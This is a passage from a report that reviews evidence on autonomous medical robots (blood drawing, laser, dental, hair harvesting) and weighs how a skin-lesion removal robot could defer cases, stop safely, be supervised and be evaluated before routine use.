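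None of these robots injected a local anaesthetic. A robot may be able to, since Aletta already guides a needle under the skin, and its ultrasound could help it avoid injecting into a blood vessel. To check that the skin is numb, the robot could touch several points around the planned cut with a sharp tip. It should ask specifically whether any of them feels sharp or painful, because patients can often still feel pressure. Repeating the test before stitching would show whether the anaesthetic was wearing off.

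These checks need a patient who can understand and answer. The registry entry for Aletta's trial programme, *Autonomous Blood Drawing Optimization and Performance Testing (ADOPT)* (2023), excludes people who cannot follow instructions. A removal robot would also have to refer such patients to a clinician.

### What people still did

In every study on awake people, someone else prepared the patient or chose the area to treat.

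| Machine | People treated | What the machine did | What a person did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aletta | 1,633 | Found a vein, applied the tourniquet, cleaned the skin, inserted the needle, changed the tubes, applied a bandage | Labelled and loaded the tubes, supervised, checked that the tubes were full |
| Facial laser robot | 17 in the main trial | Scanned the face, planned a path, fired the pulses | Chose the area, protected the eyes and hair |
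| Perceptive's dental robot | 6 | Drilled the tooth to a planned shape | Approved the plan, numbed the mouth, fitted the clamp, held down the pedal, fitted the crown |
| ARTAS | 13 in the comparison with a surgeon | Selected the follicles, set the angle, cut around them | Trimmed the hair, stretched the scalp, adjusted the depth or angle if necessary |

### Drawing blood

Vitestro's blood-drawing robot, Aletta, provides the best evidence that a robot can put a sharp instrument into an awake person without human guidance. Its main trial ran in 2025 at three outpatient blood-drawing departments in the Netherlands. Luuk Giesen, Vitestro's chief medical officer and the trial's lead author, reported in *Performance, safety, and patient experience of an autonomous robotic phlebotomy device* (Clinical Chemistry, 2026) that staff approached patients at random when they came in for a routine test,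 and that the great majority agreed to take part.

The robot uses near-infrared light to model the arm and find a starting point. It then uses ultrasound to measure the depth, width and direction of the veins, and Doppler ultrasound, which detects the direction of blood flow, to check that the vessel is not an artery. It inserts the needle only if a vein meets its criteria.

The robot screened 1,743 patients and found no suitable vein in 110 (6%), who were sent to a phlebotomist. It drew blood at the first attempt from 94.5% of the other 1,633 and failed with about 90. The success rate among everyone screened was 88.5%, according to epocrates' *First autonomous blood draw robot authorized by FDA* (2026).

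The robot's 94.5% is within the published range for trained American phlebotomists, 93% to 97%, but the comparison makes the robot look better than it is if the phlebotomists also had to attempt the difficult patients. The 88.5% figure, which counts refusals as failures, is below that range and below the 92% that Albert gives for one Chicago hospital. But the refusals did little harm, because the 110 people the robot turned away lost a few minutes and had no extra needle stick.

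The robot also did well in patients who are often hard to draw blood from. It succeeded at the first attempt in 97.4% of people with obesity, 93.4% of those aged 65 and over, and 92.7% of those who said their veins were difficult. Phlebotomists typically succeed in 75% to 85% of the last group, although the robot had already excluded some of the hardest cases. Albert reported that Vitestro had earlier presented a 99% success rate for people with difficult veins, so early company results in small groups deserve caution.

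Adverse events followed 0.6% of the draws, affecting about 10 patients, and all were mild. Most were vasovagal reactions, though The Pathologist's *Robotic Phlebotomy Rivals Human Care* (2026) also mentions minor haematomas (bruises). JUCM's *Blood Drawing Robot Rarely Misses. Patients Seem To Like It* reports no serious events. Even with none among 1,633 patients, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 440 (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). The registry entry describes the seven-day follow-up as passive, which suggests that staff would hear of a late problem only if the patient reported it.

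Ninety per cent of the patients rated the pain as similar to or less than that of an ordinary blood draw. About 47% said they would prefer the robot next time, 35% had no preference and 18% wanted a person. The trial had no comparison group treated by phlebotomists, so patients were comparing the robot with their memories of earlier tests. Aletta hides the needle from view, which may have helped. In a separate American test, 86% of 78 outpatients said they would accept a robotic blood draw, but the robot had only scanned their arms.

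Vitestro funded the Dutch trial, and several of its authors work for the company or own shares in it, as Dark Daily (2026) noted. Other results make the trial's success rate more credible. An earlier phase of the programme had a 95% success rate, according to Deswal (2024), *Vitestro's robotic blood drawing device meets trial endpoints*. The review *Intelligent blood collection robot* reports that a different robot at a Shanghai hospital succeeded in 94.3% of punctures among 6,255 patients.

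A skin robot could copy Aletta's way of deciding whether to proceed. Aletta uses one imaging method to find a vein and another to confirm it before inserting the needle, and it passes the patient on if no vein is good enough. The skin robot could use dermoscopy to identify the lesion, then OCT to check that its base is shallow enough to cut beneath.

Inserting a needle is less relevant to removing lesions. A needle follows one straight line to its target, whereas an excision follows a curved border at a controlled depth. The whole blood draw takes about two and a half minutes, while stitching alone took the most recent suturing robot about ten. A failed needle attempt leaves a puncture that soon closes. The Aletta programme also excluded arms with tattoos, scars, healed burns, swelling or infection at the elbow crease, so the results are little evidence of how such a robot would handle abnormal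 skin.

### Firing a laser at the face

In their split-face trial, Chan and colleagues treated each of 17 healthy volunteers once, with the robot working on the right side of the face and a human operator on the left. They covered patches of the forehead and cheeks with a charcoal mask, so each pulse burned a visible mark. The robot and the human both had to fill the patches without overlapping the pulses, because gaps leave skin untreated and overlap can discolour or blister it.

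The robot covered 60.2% of the area and the human 43.6%. But the robot took 107 seconds on average and the human 79, so both covered about 0.55% of the area per second. The human might have come closer to the robot's coverage by taking longer. Nobody had side effects or rated the pain above 1 on a scale that normally runs to 10. A month later, the researchers found no difference between the two sides in wrinkles, spots, texture or pores. They had made only one pass with the laser, while the usual treatment takes three to five.

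In 12 earlier comparisons by Muddassir and colleagues, the robot covered 70% of the surface on average and an experienced operator covered 50%. Round pulses side by side in a square grid can cover at most 78.5%, so the robot was close to that limit. Its coverage was also more consistent, ranging from 65% to 78%, compared with 37% to 66% for the operator. In the first three comparisons listed, the operator was within four percentage points of the robot, which suggests that a careful operator can nearly match it but does not always do so. RODS Tech, a Hong Kong company, helped to fund both studies, and one of its employees co-wrote the later one.

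Chan and colleagues concluded that the robot is more reliable and accurate than a human. Their data support this for spacing pulses evenly, a repetitive job that people find tiring, but do not show that patients end up with better skin.

Laser pulses suit a moving patient because each one lasts only a few nanoseconds, during which a flinching face hardly moves. The robot can check its position between pulses, and a stray pulse at these settings does little damage. A laser that vaporised a lesion pulse by pulse would have some of the same protection. A blade would preserve the tissue for the pathologist, but it stays in the skin throughout the cut, so movement at any moment can spoil the margin.

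### Reshaping a tooth

Ciriello and colleagues treated six patients at a dental clinic in Colombia. Each needed a crown, an artificial cap that fits over a tooth that the dentist has drilled to shape. Once the dentist had scanned the tooth and approved a digital plan, a technician could make the crown before the robot started drilling. On the day of treatment, the dentist numbed the mouth, attached the clamp, pressed the pedal and watched the robot drill.

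The finished shape differed from the plan by 0.039 mm on average. When the researchers also counted its position relative to the neighbouring teeth, the error was 0.07 to 0.11 mm. Five of the six crowns fitted well enough to cement permanently, and the researchers traced the poor fit of the sixth to a manufacturing fault. Nobody reported pain or had an adverse event, but with only six patients, the true rate of adverse events could be as high as 46%.

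Most of the patients said they were relaxed while the robot worked near their faces, and one was apprehensive at first. The researchers had excluded people who had high dental anxiety, could not lie flat for 45 minutes, or could not keep their mouth open for up to 20 minutes. Four of the six authors work for Perceptive.

A 2026 paper on automated crown preparation is sometimes confused with this work. In *Development and Evaluation of an Automated Robotic System for Full Crown Preparation*, Fang, Liu and colleagues tested a Chinese robot with infrared tracking, but only on dental models. It took about 350 seconds per tooth, compared with 584 for a conventional guided method, and was more accurate. MedBound Times' *AI-Powered Robotic System Performs Tooth Crown Preparation in Minutes* reports these results alongside a 15-minute treatment of a human patient, which Perceptive carried out. The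 Zurich robot, which also clamps to the jaw, has so far drilled only plastic and ceramic teeth.

The robot in the Colombian study was at least ten times as accurate as the robots that cut soft tissue in the previous section, mainly because a tooth is hard and keeps its shape. The clamp holds the neighbouring teeth, which stay at a fixed distance from the tooth being drilled. A frame on the skin would reduce the effect of breathing and small body movements, but the lesion inside it could still stretch, sink or slide as the blade pressed on it. The study is therefore good evidence that awake patients will tolerate a robot working on them for several minutes, but weak evidence about how accurately a robot could cut their skin.

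### Harvesting hair follicles

The ARTAS hair-transplant robot, whose round cuts resemble the punch removal of a small mole, has been in use for more than a decade. After its cameras locate a group of hairs, a sharp inner needle pierces the skin, and a blunt outer needle rotates around the follicles to separate them from the tissue. The surgeon can change the depth and angle of either needle at any time. In the latest version, the operator can also plan the layout for the bald area, and the robot places the grafts, according to *Comprehensive Review on Hair Loss and Restorative Techniques*.

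Zhu and colleagues compared ARTAS with an experienced surgeon using a hand-held drill. They randomly assigned one side of each man's donor area to the robot and the other to the surgeon. The table gives the averages for the 13 men.

| Measure | ARTAS | Surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| Punches that yielded a usable graft | 82.1% | 90.0% |
| Extracted grafts discarded as unusable | 10.7% | 5.5% |
| Extracted hairs cut through | 13.2% | 14.0% |

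ARTAS had a lower yield than the surgeon in 12 of the 13 men, which would be very unlikely if the two methods were equally good. The paper nevertheless describes the difference as not statistically significant. ARTAS may have had a lower yield partly because it took many more single-hair grafts (27% of its total, compared with 7% for the surgeon), which are useless if their only hair is damaged. After a year, hair growth and patient satisfaction were similar. No one had an infection, excessive scarring or severe pain.

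The robot's safety record over nearly 12,000 punches in these 13 men is encouraging, although a tensioner held the skin taut and a surgeon was present. Its accuracy is less reassuring, because nearly one punch in five failed to produce a usable graft, and *Robotic Horizons in Plastic Surgery* notes that ARTAS is less accurate with certain types of hair. A hair surgeon can accept such losses because the scalp has thousands of other follicles, but a robot removing a mole has only one target.

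## Handing a case back before, during and after the procedure

A removal robot can hand a patient to a clinician before it cuts, partway through the operation, or after the laboratory report. If it does so before cutting, the lesion is still intact and the main drawback is delay.

### What the clinician needs before the cut

The harm a delay causes depends on its length and the type of lesion. Garbe, Keim and colleagues (2026), in *Years of life lost in patients with a false-negative diagnosis*, followed 9,063 melanoma patients in a German registry. Doctors had first diagnosed 206 of the melanomas (2.3%) as benign, and the median time to the correct diagnosis was 24 months. Ten-year survival from melanoma was 62% in this group and 85% in patients whose first diagnosis was correct. The gap probably overstates the effect of delay, because a pathologist's mistake is discovered only when the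 cancer returns or spreads. A few weeks in a queue is also a much shorter delay than two years, provided someone makes sure the wait doesn't grow.

The clinician should receive the dermoscopic images, any earlier ones, a wider photograph showing where the lesion is, and the patient's history. The robot should also send its estimated probability of each cancer and its reason for deferring, because the reason often determines the next step. In the North West England study of DERM, Earnshaw and colleagues report that dermatologists reviewed 519 of the software's assessments, 208 of them (40%) because the image was unsuitable. A robot could avoid many such referrals by taking another picture while the patient is still there, but a lesion on the sole of the foot needs an in-person examination however good the picture is.

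Urgent cases need a faster route than uncertain ones. Sorting them by the software's label would be risky. Earnshaw and colleagues warn that a service might give low priority to actinic keratoses, but DERM labelled one invasive melanoma as an actinic keratosis. It would be better to sort cases by the expected loss described in the section on thresholds. With the illustrative losses used there, a case with a 5% chance of melanoma would come before one with a 30% chance of basal cell carcinoma. Every case also needs a maximum wait, or a melanoma with a low score could wait indefinitely.

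The experience of the clinician who reviews a referred case matters too. *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (Dermatology Times, 2026) describes a study in which expert dermatologists were right 74.2% of the time when choosing among nine diagnostic categories, compared with an average of 65.9% for all the physicians. A service that gave referred cases to junior staff would catch fewer of the cancers among them.

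### The workload from 1,000 lesions a week

Suppose a service assesses 1,000 lesions a week, 60 of them malignant, with one of the two programs from the worked example on thresholds. The program that defers 31% of lesions sends about 310 cases to clinicians, and the one that defers 60% sends about 600. At an assumed five minutes per case, clinicians would spend 26 or 50 hours a week reading them. With either program, 57 of the referred cases are cancers. If 17% of lesions also had unusable images, as in the North West study, the totals would rise to about 430 and 670 cases, or 36 and 56 hours. These hours cover only looking at the images, so appointments and biopsies would take more time.

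In 25 hours a week, the clinicians can read 300 cases. With 310 referrals a week, the backlog grows by 10 a week, and after a year a new patient waits less than two weeks. With 600 referrals, it grows by 300 a week. After ten weeks, 3,000 people are waiting, about 285 of them with cancer, and a new patient waits ten weeks.

The easiest way to shorten the queue is to raise the deferral threshold so that the robot treats more lesions itself. Results from the DERM-005 trial for two sets of thresholds give a rough idea of how many more cancers the robot would miss. Applied to the same 1,000 lesions, the less cautious set would save about 95 reviews a week, or eight hours. It would also pass about 1.8 more cancers a week as benign, or more than 90 a year. This estimate is shaky because the two sets differed by only two cancers out of 67. With the illustrative costs used earlier, the added harm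 would roughly equal the saving if the robot keeps the tissue, but would be about 17 times the saving if it destroys the tissue.

There is a serious argument for letting the referral threshold depend on how many cases are already waiting. In *To Defer or Not to Defer*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) model a system that either accepts a language model's answer or refers the question to an expert with a backlog. Each referral delays later ones, so the best threshold depends on the length of the queue. When the queue is full, the system cannot refer any more questions. They tested their method on mathematics and medical exam questions. When experts fell behind, it did much better than a method that ignored the queue.

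Their model has only two options, but a skin clinic can also leave the lesion alone and book fewer patients. Postponing the removal of a benign growth does little harm, so if referrals exceed capacity, the robot should take on fewer new patients until clinicians catch up. A service that still wanted a higher threshold should change it openly, within a limit set by the regulator, and tell patients about the added risk. Otherwise, it would shorten the queue by exposing patients to a risk they don't know about.

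Saketos and colleagues also found a problem that applies to robots. In their model, the system learns whether an answer was right only if it defers the question. If it is too confident about one kind of case, it stops deferring those cases and so never gets the feedback that would correct it. Their method avoids this by assuming the worst about any kind of case on which it has little evidence. A robot that sends every specimen for histology also avoids the problem, because it learns from the lesions it treats as well as those it defers.

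### Influence of the machine's opinion

A clinician who sees the robot's opinion may give it too much weight. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it. Anchoring is a milder effect, in which a person's judgement shifts towards the first opinion they see.

The clearest experiment comes from breast imaging. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms graded correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The effect may not be the same size in a clinic, because the suggestions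 came from the researchers rather than a working product, and users would soon stop trusting a system that was wrong so often.

Other experiments found smaller effects. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, measured a 7% rate of automation bias, where people gave up a correct first opinion for the software's wrong one. Time pressure did not make this more frequent but seemed to make its effects worse, which is another reason to avoid an overloaded queue. In a trial cited by *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology*, clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3% when they saw systematically biased predictions.

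Dermatologists expect a malignant result from an AI to influence them more than a benign one. In a survey described by *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, 76% said they would be more likely to biopsy a lesion they thought benign if an AI classified it as malignant, and 73% said they would be no less likely to biopsy a suspicious lesion if the AI classified it as benign. These are stated intentions, and the radiologists' actual behaviour suggests treating them with caution. If dermatologists do behave this way, most of the bias in deferred cases would lead to unnecessary biopsies, which are the safer kind of error. It is more dangerous when the robot defers a lesion with a displayed risk of 3%, because a hurried clinician may find that number reassuring.

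One remedy is to ask clinicians for their own opinion first. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that the researchers who ran a *Nature Medicine* study suggested this design. It would probably help, but the 7% in the pathology experiment had already reached a correct opinion independently. The software could start by showing the images, history and any image problem, and reveal the probability only after the clinician has recorded a diagnosis. Placing urgent cases at the front of the queue would still reveal part of the robot's assessment.

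It also helps if the clinician can check the reasons for a referral. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, readers of chest X-rays looked back at the original image more often when the AI was wrong, especially if its explanation pointed to something they could verify. A robot could mark the part of the mole that raised its estimate of the cancer risk.

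### Whether clinicians lose skill

If a robot handles the easy lesions, dermatologists will see a higher proportion of cancers. In the example with 310 referrals, 18% of the cases they read are cancers, compared with 6% of all lesions. They might get better at hard cases through practice, or lose their sense of what ordinary benign lesions look like. That risk is greater for trainees, because they usually learn on ordinary cases.

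The best evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, where software points out growths called polyps on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion* cites a study that looked at colonoscopies done without AI. In these procedures, doctors' detection rate for adenomas, polyps that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after the doctors began using AI in other procedures.

A later trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after use of the software. Among the inexperienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, the last rate was no different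 from the first. The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed. The trial could still have missed a moderate loss, because its confidence intervals include odds of detection about a fifth to a quarter lower than at the start.

In both studies, the doctors kept seeing every kind of patient. Nobody seems to have tested what happens to dermatologists who see only the difficult cases a machine refers to them. A service could help them keep their skills by mixing some cleared lesions into their reading queue without marking them as cleared. Reading 5% of the 690 lesions cleared each week would take about three hours and would also reveal some of the robot's mistakes.

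### When to stop partway through

Once the robot has started cutting, it should stop if the tissue, the patient or its tracking departs from the plan. The safe response depends on the cause. The table gives one possible scheme, but its exact limits would need testing on living skin.

| Reason to stop | Possible sign | Safe stopping state |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected pigment or depth | The base of the cut does not match the scan | Tool out, loose tissue left attached, clinician decides whether to remove the whole lesion |
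| Bleeding | The red area keeps growing after a set period of pressure | Robot keeps pressing until a person takes over |
| Lost tracking | The camera cannot find the marks beside the lesion | Cutting power off, tool out, new images before any restart |
| Distress or fainting | The patient releases or squeezes the switch, calls out or goes limp | Tool out, arm clear of the patient, call for help |

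Withdrawing every instrument is not always safe. For *Emergency undocking in robotic surgery*, Ryan, Shakir and Francis (2026) asked 52 surgeons, assistants and other specialists from ten countries how to remove a surgical robot in an emergency. Everyone who voted on this agreed that an arm controlling bleeding should stay in place until staff have another way to control it. The panel also agreed that the surgeon should announce the emergency aloud and name any arm that must stay, and that the team should repeat the instruction. These are expert opinions about much larger operations, but the rule about bleeding also applies to a skin robot pressing a pad on a wound.

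The panel also wanted bedside staff to wait for the surgeon's explicit instruction before removing instruments. An autonomous robot has no surgeon at the controls to give that instruction, so a clinic would have to name someone in the room with the authority and training to move the robot away.

Training makes teams much faster at responding to an emergency during robotic surgery. Hübler, Hensel and colleagues (2026), in *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery*, simulated a cardiac arrest during a robotic operation. Six teams took 58 seconds on average to begin chest compressions at the first attempt. After training, they took 32 seconds in an unannounced repeat three to five months later. Removing the robot took 21 seconds with one model and 41 seconds with the other. Cardiac arrest is probably very rare in minor skin surgery, but one person should still be able to push a skin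 robot's arm aside in a few seconds, even without power.

### Why a half-removed lesion is harder to treat

Like moles treated by laser, partly shaved moles often grow back and can then resemble melanoma. Okada, Heck and Bakos (2025), in *Histological and immunohistochemical findings in recurrent nevi*, examined regrown moles from an earlier study in which doctors had shaved off 224 ordinary moles. Within six months, 58 (26%) grew back. In 29% of these, pigment cells had spread upwards through the top layer of the skin, a pattern associated with melanoma, and 15.5% contained abnormal-looking cells. Special stains can help pathologists tell a regrown mole from a melanoma.

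If the lesion was a melanoma from the start, a partial specimen can make it look less serious than it is. Freeman and colleagues cite a series of 1,783 melanoma patients. Among those with much of the lesion left after a partial biopsy, the average measured thickness increased from 0.66 mm in the biopsy to 1.07 mm when surgeons removed the rest, and 21% moved to a more advanced stage. They also cite an Australian study in which the odds of a wrong laboratory diagnosis were 16.6 times higher after a punch biopsy than after removal of the whole lesion.

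If a robot stops partway through a removal because the diagnosis is in doubt, the patient may be worse off than if it had finished. For a suspected melanoma, *Primary Cutaneous Melanoma* recommends cutting out the entire visible lesion with a margin of 1 to 3 mm. If the robot finds unexpected pigment halfway through a shave, a clinician should ideally remove the rest at the same visit and send both pieces to the laboratory with their positions marked. A clinic without anyone who can do this should not let a robot operate on pigmented lesions.

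### Robots that ask for help

A robot could stop earlier if it detected that a situation was unfamiliar. In *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing*, Empleo, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained several neural networks on the same set of about 100 demonstrations of inserting a needle. The movements the networks predict differ more from one another in unfamiliar situations, so the spread of the predictions serves as a measure of uncertainty. If the spread is much larger than in normal runs, the robot returns control to the surgeon.

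In simulation, the system detected badly placed cameras. It was slower to detect a dropped needle, which fell at step 8 of the procedure but set off the alarm only at step 30. Empleo and colleagues suggest that the gripper or the practice pad hid most of the needle, so the picture changed little. They let the robot continue after each alarm to see what it would do, so they did not test a handover to a surgeon.

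The test can also raise false alarms. Its significance level is 5%, so about one check in 20 could raise an alarm when nothing is wrong, or about five in a procedure with 100 checks. The robot could wait for several alarms in a row, but then it would react even later to a real problem.

Empleo and colleagues add a second safeguard, a boundary around the wound that the tool may not cross, whatever movement the networks output. They tested it only on recorded movements. For a skin robot, a boundary just outside the planned cut may be more valuable than the uncertainty estimate, because it works even if nobody notices a problem.

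### Whether a person on standby makes the robot safe

Manufacturers can answer many of these worries by pointing out that a trained person is watching. There is good evidence that people can rescue a robot from some failures. With one or two human corrections, the suturing robot STITCH 2.0 finished every wound in its tests. Dermatologists reviewing DERM's decisions have caught cancers that it missed. In the cardiac arrest simulation, every team started compressions within two minutes.

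In all these examples, the person had at least several seconds to act. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of automated-car research, relates the outcome of a takeover to the time the person needs and the time available. In one driving study cited by *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, people took an average of 1.27 seconds to start steering when partial automation failed, compared with 0.69 seconds when they were already steering. In 1.27 seconds, a needle cutting at 2 mm per second would cross the whole margin around a benign lesion.

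Supervisors of a skin robot might do better than these drivers, since they would know which moments are risky and could keep a hand on the stop button. The same source cites evidence that drivers who understand a system's limits can brake almost as quickly as those driving manually. But Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues found in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (2020) that reactions depended on how severe the failure was and how much else the driver had to think about. Their model predicts high rates of unsafe outcomes when automation fails without warning.

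Inexperienced supervisors may also wait for an obvious sign of trouble. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), a study of people overseeing a robot as it explored an area, novices tended to step in when the robot stopped or got stuck. Experts gave it more time but also reacted to inefficient movement. A robot that cuts 1 mm too shallow keeps moving, so its supervisor might not notice the error.

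A person on standby is a good safeguard against problems that develop slowly and visibly, such as a tangled thread, steady bleeding or a faint. The robot itself has to prevent errors that happen quickly and without visible signs, by cutting slowly, staying within a fixed boundary and taking new images often.

### One supervisor for several machines

A robot saves little labour if it needs its own attendant. In *Aletta brings autonomous robotics into routine blood collection*, Shroff (2026) reports that one phlebotomist may supervise up to three Aletta blood-drawing robots. Albert reported that a planned study at the Mayo Clinic would probably have one supervisor for each machine, partly because staff also had to obtain patients' consent. Health systems still have to decide when the supervisor should step in.

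The right number of robots per supervisor depends on how often the robots need help and how long a patient can safely wait for it. If each skin robot needs a person for 10% of its operating time, independently of the others, then when one of three robots needs help, there is a 19% chance (1 − 0.9²) that at least one other does too. With ten robots, the chance is 61% (1 − 0.9⁹). A patient can wait a few minutes with a plaster on after a failed blood draw, but should not have to wait with a bleeding wound. The robots could reduce such clashes by starting a cut only when the supervisor is free, but they would then treat fewer patients.

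Remote supervision works well for reading images before the cut and laboratory reports afterwards. During the cut, a remote clinician can stop the robot and give advice but cannot press on a wound or catch a patient who is fainting, so someone trained must be in the room. Patients may want that person to be a surgeon. In *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, everyone interviewed expected the surgeon to be physically present even if a robot operated. People might not insist on this for the removal of a skin tag.

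### Recall after the laboratory report

Even if the operation goes smoothly, some lesions will prove to be cancer. In the example of 1,000 lesions a week, the robot clears about three cancers a week, or 156 a year. If the service loses track of 1% of its laboratory reports, one or two of those patients a year will not learn that they have cancer. If 23% of reports went missing, as in the MiSTIC trial, the number would be about 36.

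The robot should open a record when it places a specimen in its container, and the record should stay open until a named clinician has read the laboratory report and someone has told the patient the result. Each day, staff should compare the number of specimens sent with the number the laboratory received, and chase any overdue reports. Patients should leave with a date by which to expect the result and a number to call if they hear nothing. If specimens go missing, the robot should stop operating until staff have found out why.

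When a report shows cancer, a clinician should contact the patient personally, within a day or two for melanoma. The surgeon who operates next needs the report, the original images, a photograph showing where the scar is, and a description of how deep the robot cut. The record should also include the software version, so that the clinic can recall everyone affected if a fault is found later.

A benign pathology report can be wrong. Of the 206 missed melanomas in the German registry, pathologists had diagnosed 100 as something else, most often a benign mole. Correcting those mistakes took a median of 29 months, compared with 19 months for melanomas that nobody had biopsied, possibly because a laboratory report is reassuring. The laboratory should therefore keep the tissue, and patients should know to come back if pigment returns.

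Old specimens and images can also spare patients an operation or a long period of worry. *Recurrent nevus phenomenon from shave excision* describes a case in which doctors compared a regrown mole with tissue from the original shave and could then reassure the patient that it was benign. *The Value of Sequential Dermoscopy in Avoiding Unnecessary Re‐Excisions of Recurrent Nevi* (Sotiri, Venturi and colleagues, 2026) describes two patients who avoided further surgery because a series of images reassured their doctors. Okada and colleagues note that a regrown mole usually appears within 6 to 12 months and stays inside the scar, whereas a returning melanoma may spread beyond it and keeps growing. A robot that photographed the scar at follow-up visits could help a clinician tell the difference.

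## What evidence would justify routine use

Before using a removal robot routinely, a health service would need a safety argument that lists the ways the robot could harm a patient, the safeguard against each, and the evidence that each safeguard works. Engineers can test some safeguards on a bench or on pig skin. Measuring how often the robot removes an unrecognised cancer is much harder, because such cancers are rare and counting them requires examining thousands of specimens.

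### The hazards and the barriers against them

*IDEAL-D Framework for Device Innovation* (Marcus, Bennett and colleagues, 2021) recommends failure modes and effects analysis for new devices. Developers list every foreseeable failure, score how likely and how severe each one is, and multiply the two scores to rank the risks. Before the first patient is treated, they must investigate any significant risk of serious harm thoroughly enough to judge which countermeasures are likely to work. The table starts such a list for a robot that cuts out lesions, but omits the scores because nobody has the data to estimate them.

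| Hazard | Barrier | Evidence the barrier needs |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cancer | Deferral threshold, fixed exclusions, histology | Histology of every lesion assessed, whether cleared or deferred |
| Wrong lesion removed | New photograph matched to the assessed one, confirmation by the patient | Tests on people with many similar moles, and a count of every mismatch |
| Cut too deep | Depth scan, fixed boundary for the tool | Depth of each specimen compared with the plan, including the worst cases |
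| Bleeding | Pressure on the wound, a trained person in the room | Tests on live animals, then timed rescues in patients |
| Infection | Sterile single-use parts, exclusion of high-risk sites | The same questions to the robot's and the doctors' patients, on the same day after surgery |
| Poor scar | Choice of technique and body site | Photographs scored by assessors who do not know who operated |
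| Lost specimen | A record that stays open until a clinician reads the report | Daily counts of specimens sent and reports received |

Multiplying the scores can rank a common, mild infection the same as a rare, fatal melanoma, although they need very different evidence. The method also considers failures one at a time, but this robot's worst outcome requires two failures.

### A missed cancer and a missing specimen

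If the robot clears a cancer but the specimen reaches a pathologist, the patient can usually still have the right operation. The danger is greatest when nobody examines the specimen either. If the two failures were independent, the share of cleared patients affected would be:

share with an undiagnosed cancer removed = residual cancer risk × share of specimens unexamined

In the worked example on thresholds, the program with 73% specificity had a residual cancer risk of 0.44%. NICE's figures for DERM imply a risk of 0.45%, based on a sensitivity of 97% in NHS data, a specificity of 42% in the company's economic model, and a cancer rate of 6%. The Irish GPs failed to send about 16% of the specimens they should have sent for examination. With a residual risk of 0.44% and 16% of specimens unexamined, about 7 in every 10,000 cleared patients would have a cancer removed, perhaps incompletely,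 without anyone knowing. If only 1% of specimens went unexamined, the figure would be about 0.4 in 10,000. In a service that cleared 50,000 lesions a year, the number of such patients would fall from 35 to 2. This improvement in specimen handling would prevent as many of these cases as a sixteenfold cut in the software's residual risk, and would probably be much easier to achieve.

The two failures are not independent, however, because doctors send the lesions that worry them and leave out those they think harmless, including any cancers they fail to recognise. The 16% is an average that includes suspicious specimens, which nearly always go to the laboratory. In the MiSTIC trial of minor surgery by GPs, researchers found no report for 28% of the lesions that GPs took for seborrhoeic keratoses. The Irish GPs did not send 71% of their curettings. At those rates, the 7 in 10,000 rises to 12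 or 31 in 10,000.

Multiplying the two rates can also overstate the danger. If staff leave only plain skin tags on a stalk unexamined, those specimens will contain fewer cancers than the rest. The only way to check the calculation is to examine a batch of the specimens that staff would have thrown away.

If a robot sent every specimen to pathology automatically, a misdiagnosed lesion would be little more likely than any other to go unexamined, because specimens are lost for reasons mostly unrelated to what they contain. But the robot's diagnosis also determines how it operates. If it mistook a melanoma for a seborrhoeic keratosis, it might scrape the lesion off and send fragments in which a pathologist could not measure the melanoma's depth. The safety argument should therefore count a specimen as examined only if it arrived intact.

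### Stages from the bench to routine use

New operations often spread without the ordered series of trials that drugs go through. Surgeons and researchers developed the IDEAL framework (Idea, Development, Exploration, Assessment and Long-term study) to change this. The middle column of the table follows *Examining the application of the IDEAL framework* and *The IDEAL framework in neurosurgery*, and the last column outlines what each stage might involve for a skin robot.

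| Stage | What happens in IDEAL | Study of a skin robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Preclinical work | Software on stored images; cutting on pig skin, then on live anaesthetised pigs, which bleed |
| 1, idea | First patients, fewer than ten and highly selected | Cuts within an area of skin that a surgeon is about to remove anyway |
| 2a, development | A few selected patients, while the technique still changes | Skin tags and small raised lesions, with a surgeon approving each plan |
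| 2b, exploration | Larger studies at several centres | Several thousand lesions, with a trained person in the room |
| 3, assessment | Comparison with standard treatment, usually randomised | Robot compared with GPs or nurses |
| 4, long-term study | Monitoring in registries | A record of every removal, including the software version |

Autonomous removal of skin lesions is still at stage 0. *Intraoperative Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Robotic Surgery* (Vasey, Lippert and colleagues, 2023) reviewed research published up to May 2022 and found 129 studies, all at that stage. Only four used live animals. The later experiments on gel, pig organs and mice are also at stage 0. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022) grades surgical tasks by their difficulty for robots on a five-level scale, with suturing at level 4 and stopping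 acute bleeding at level 5. Skin robots would have to do both, unless limited to wounds that need no stitches.

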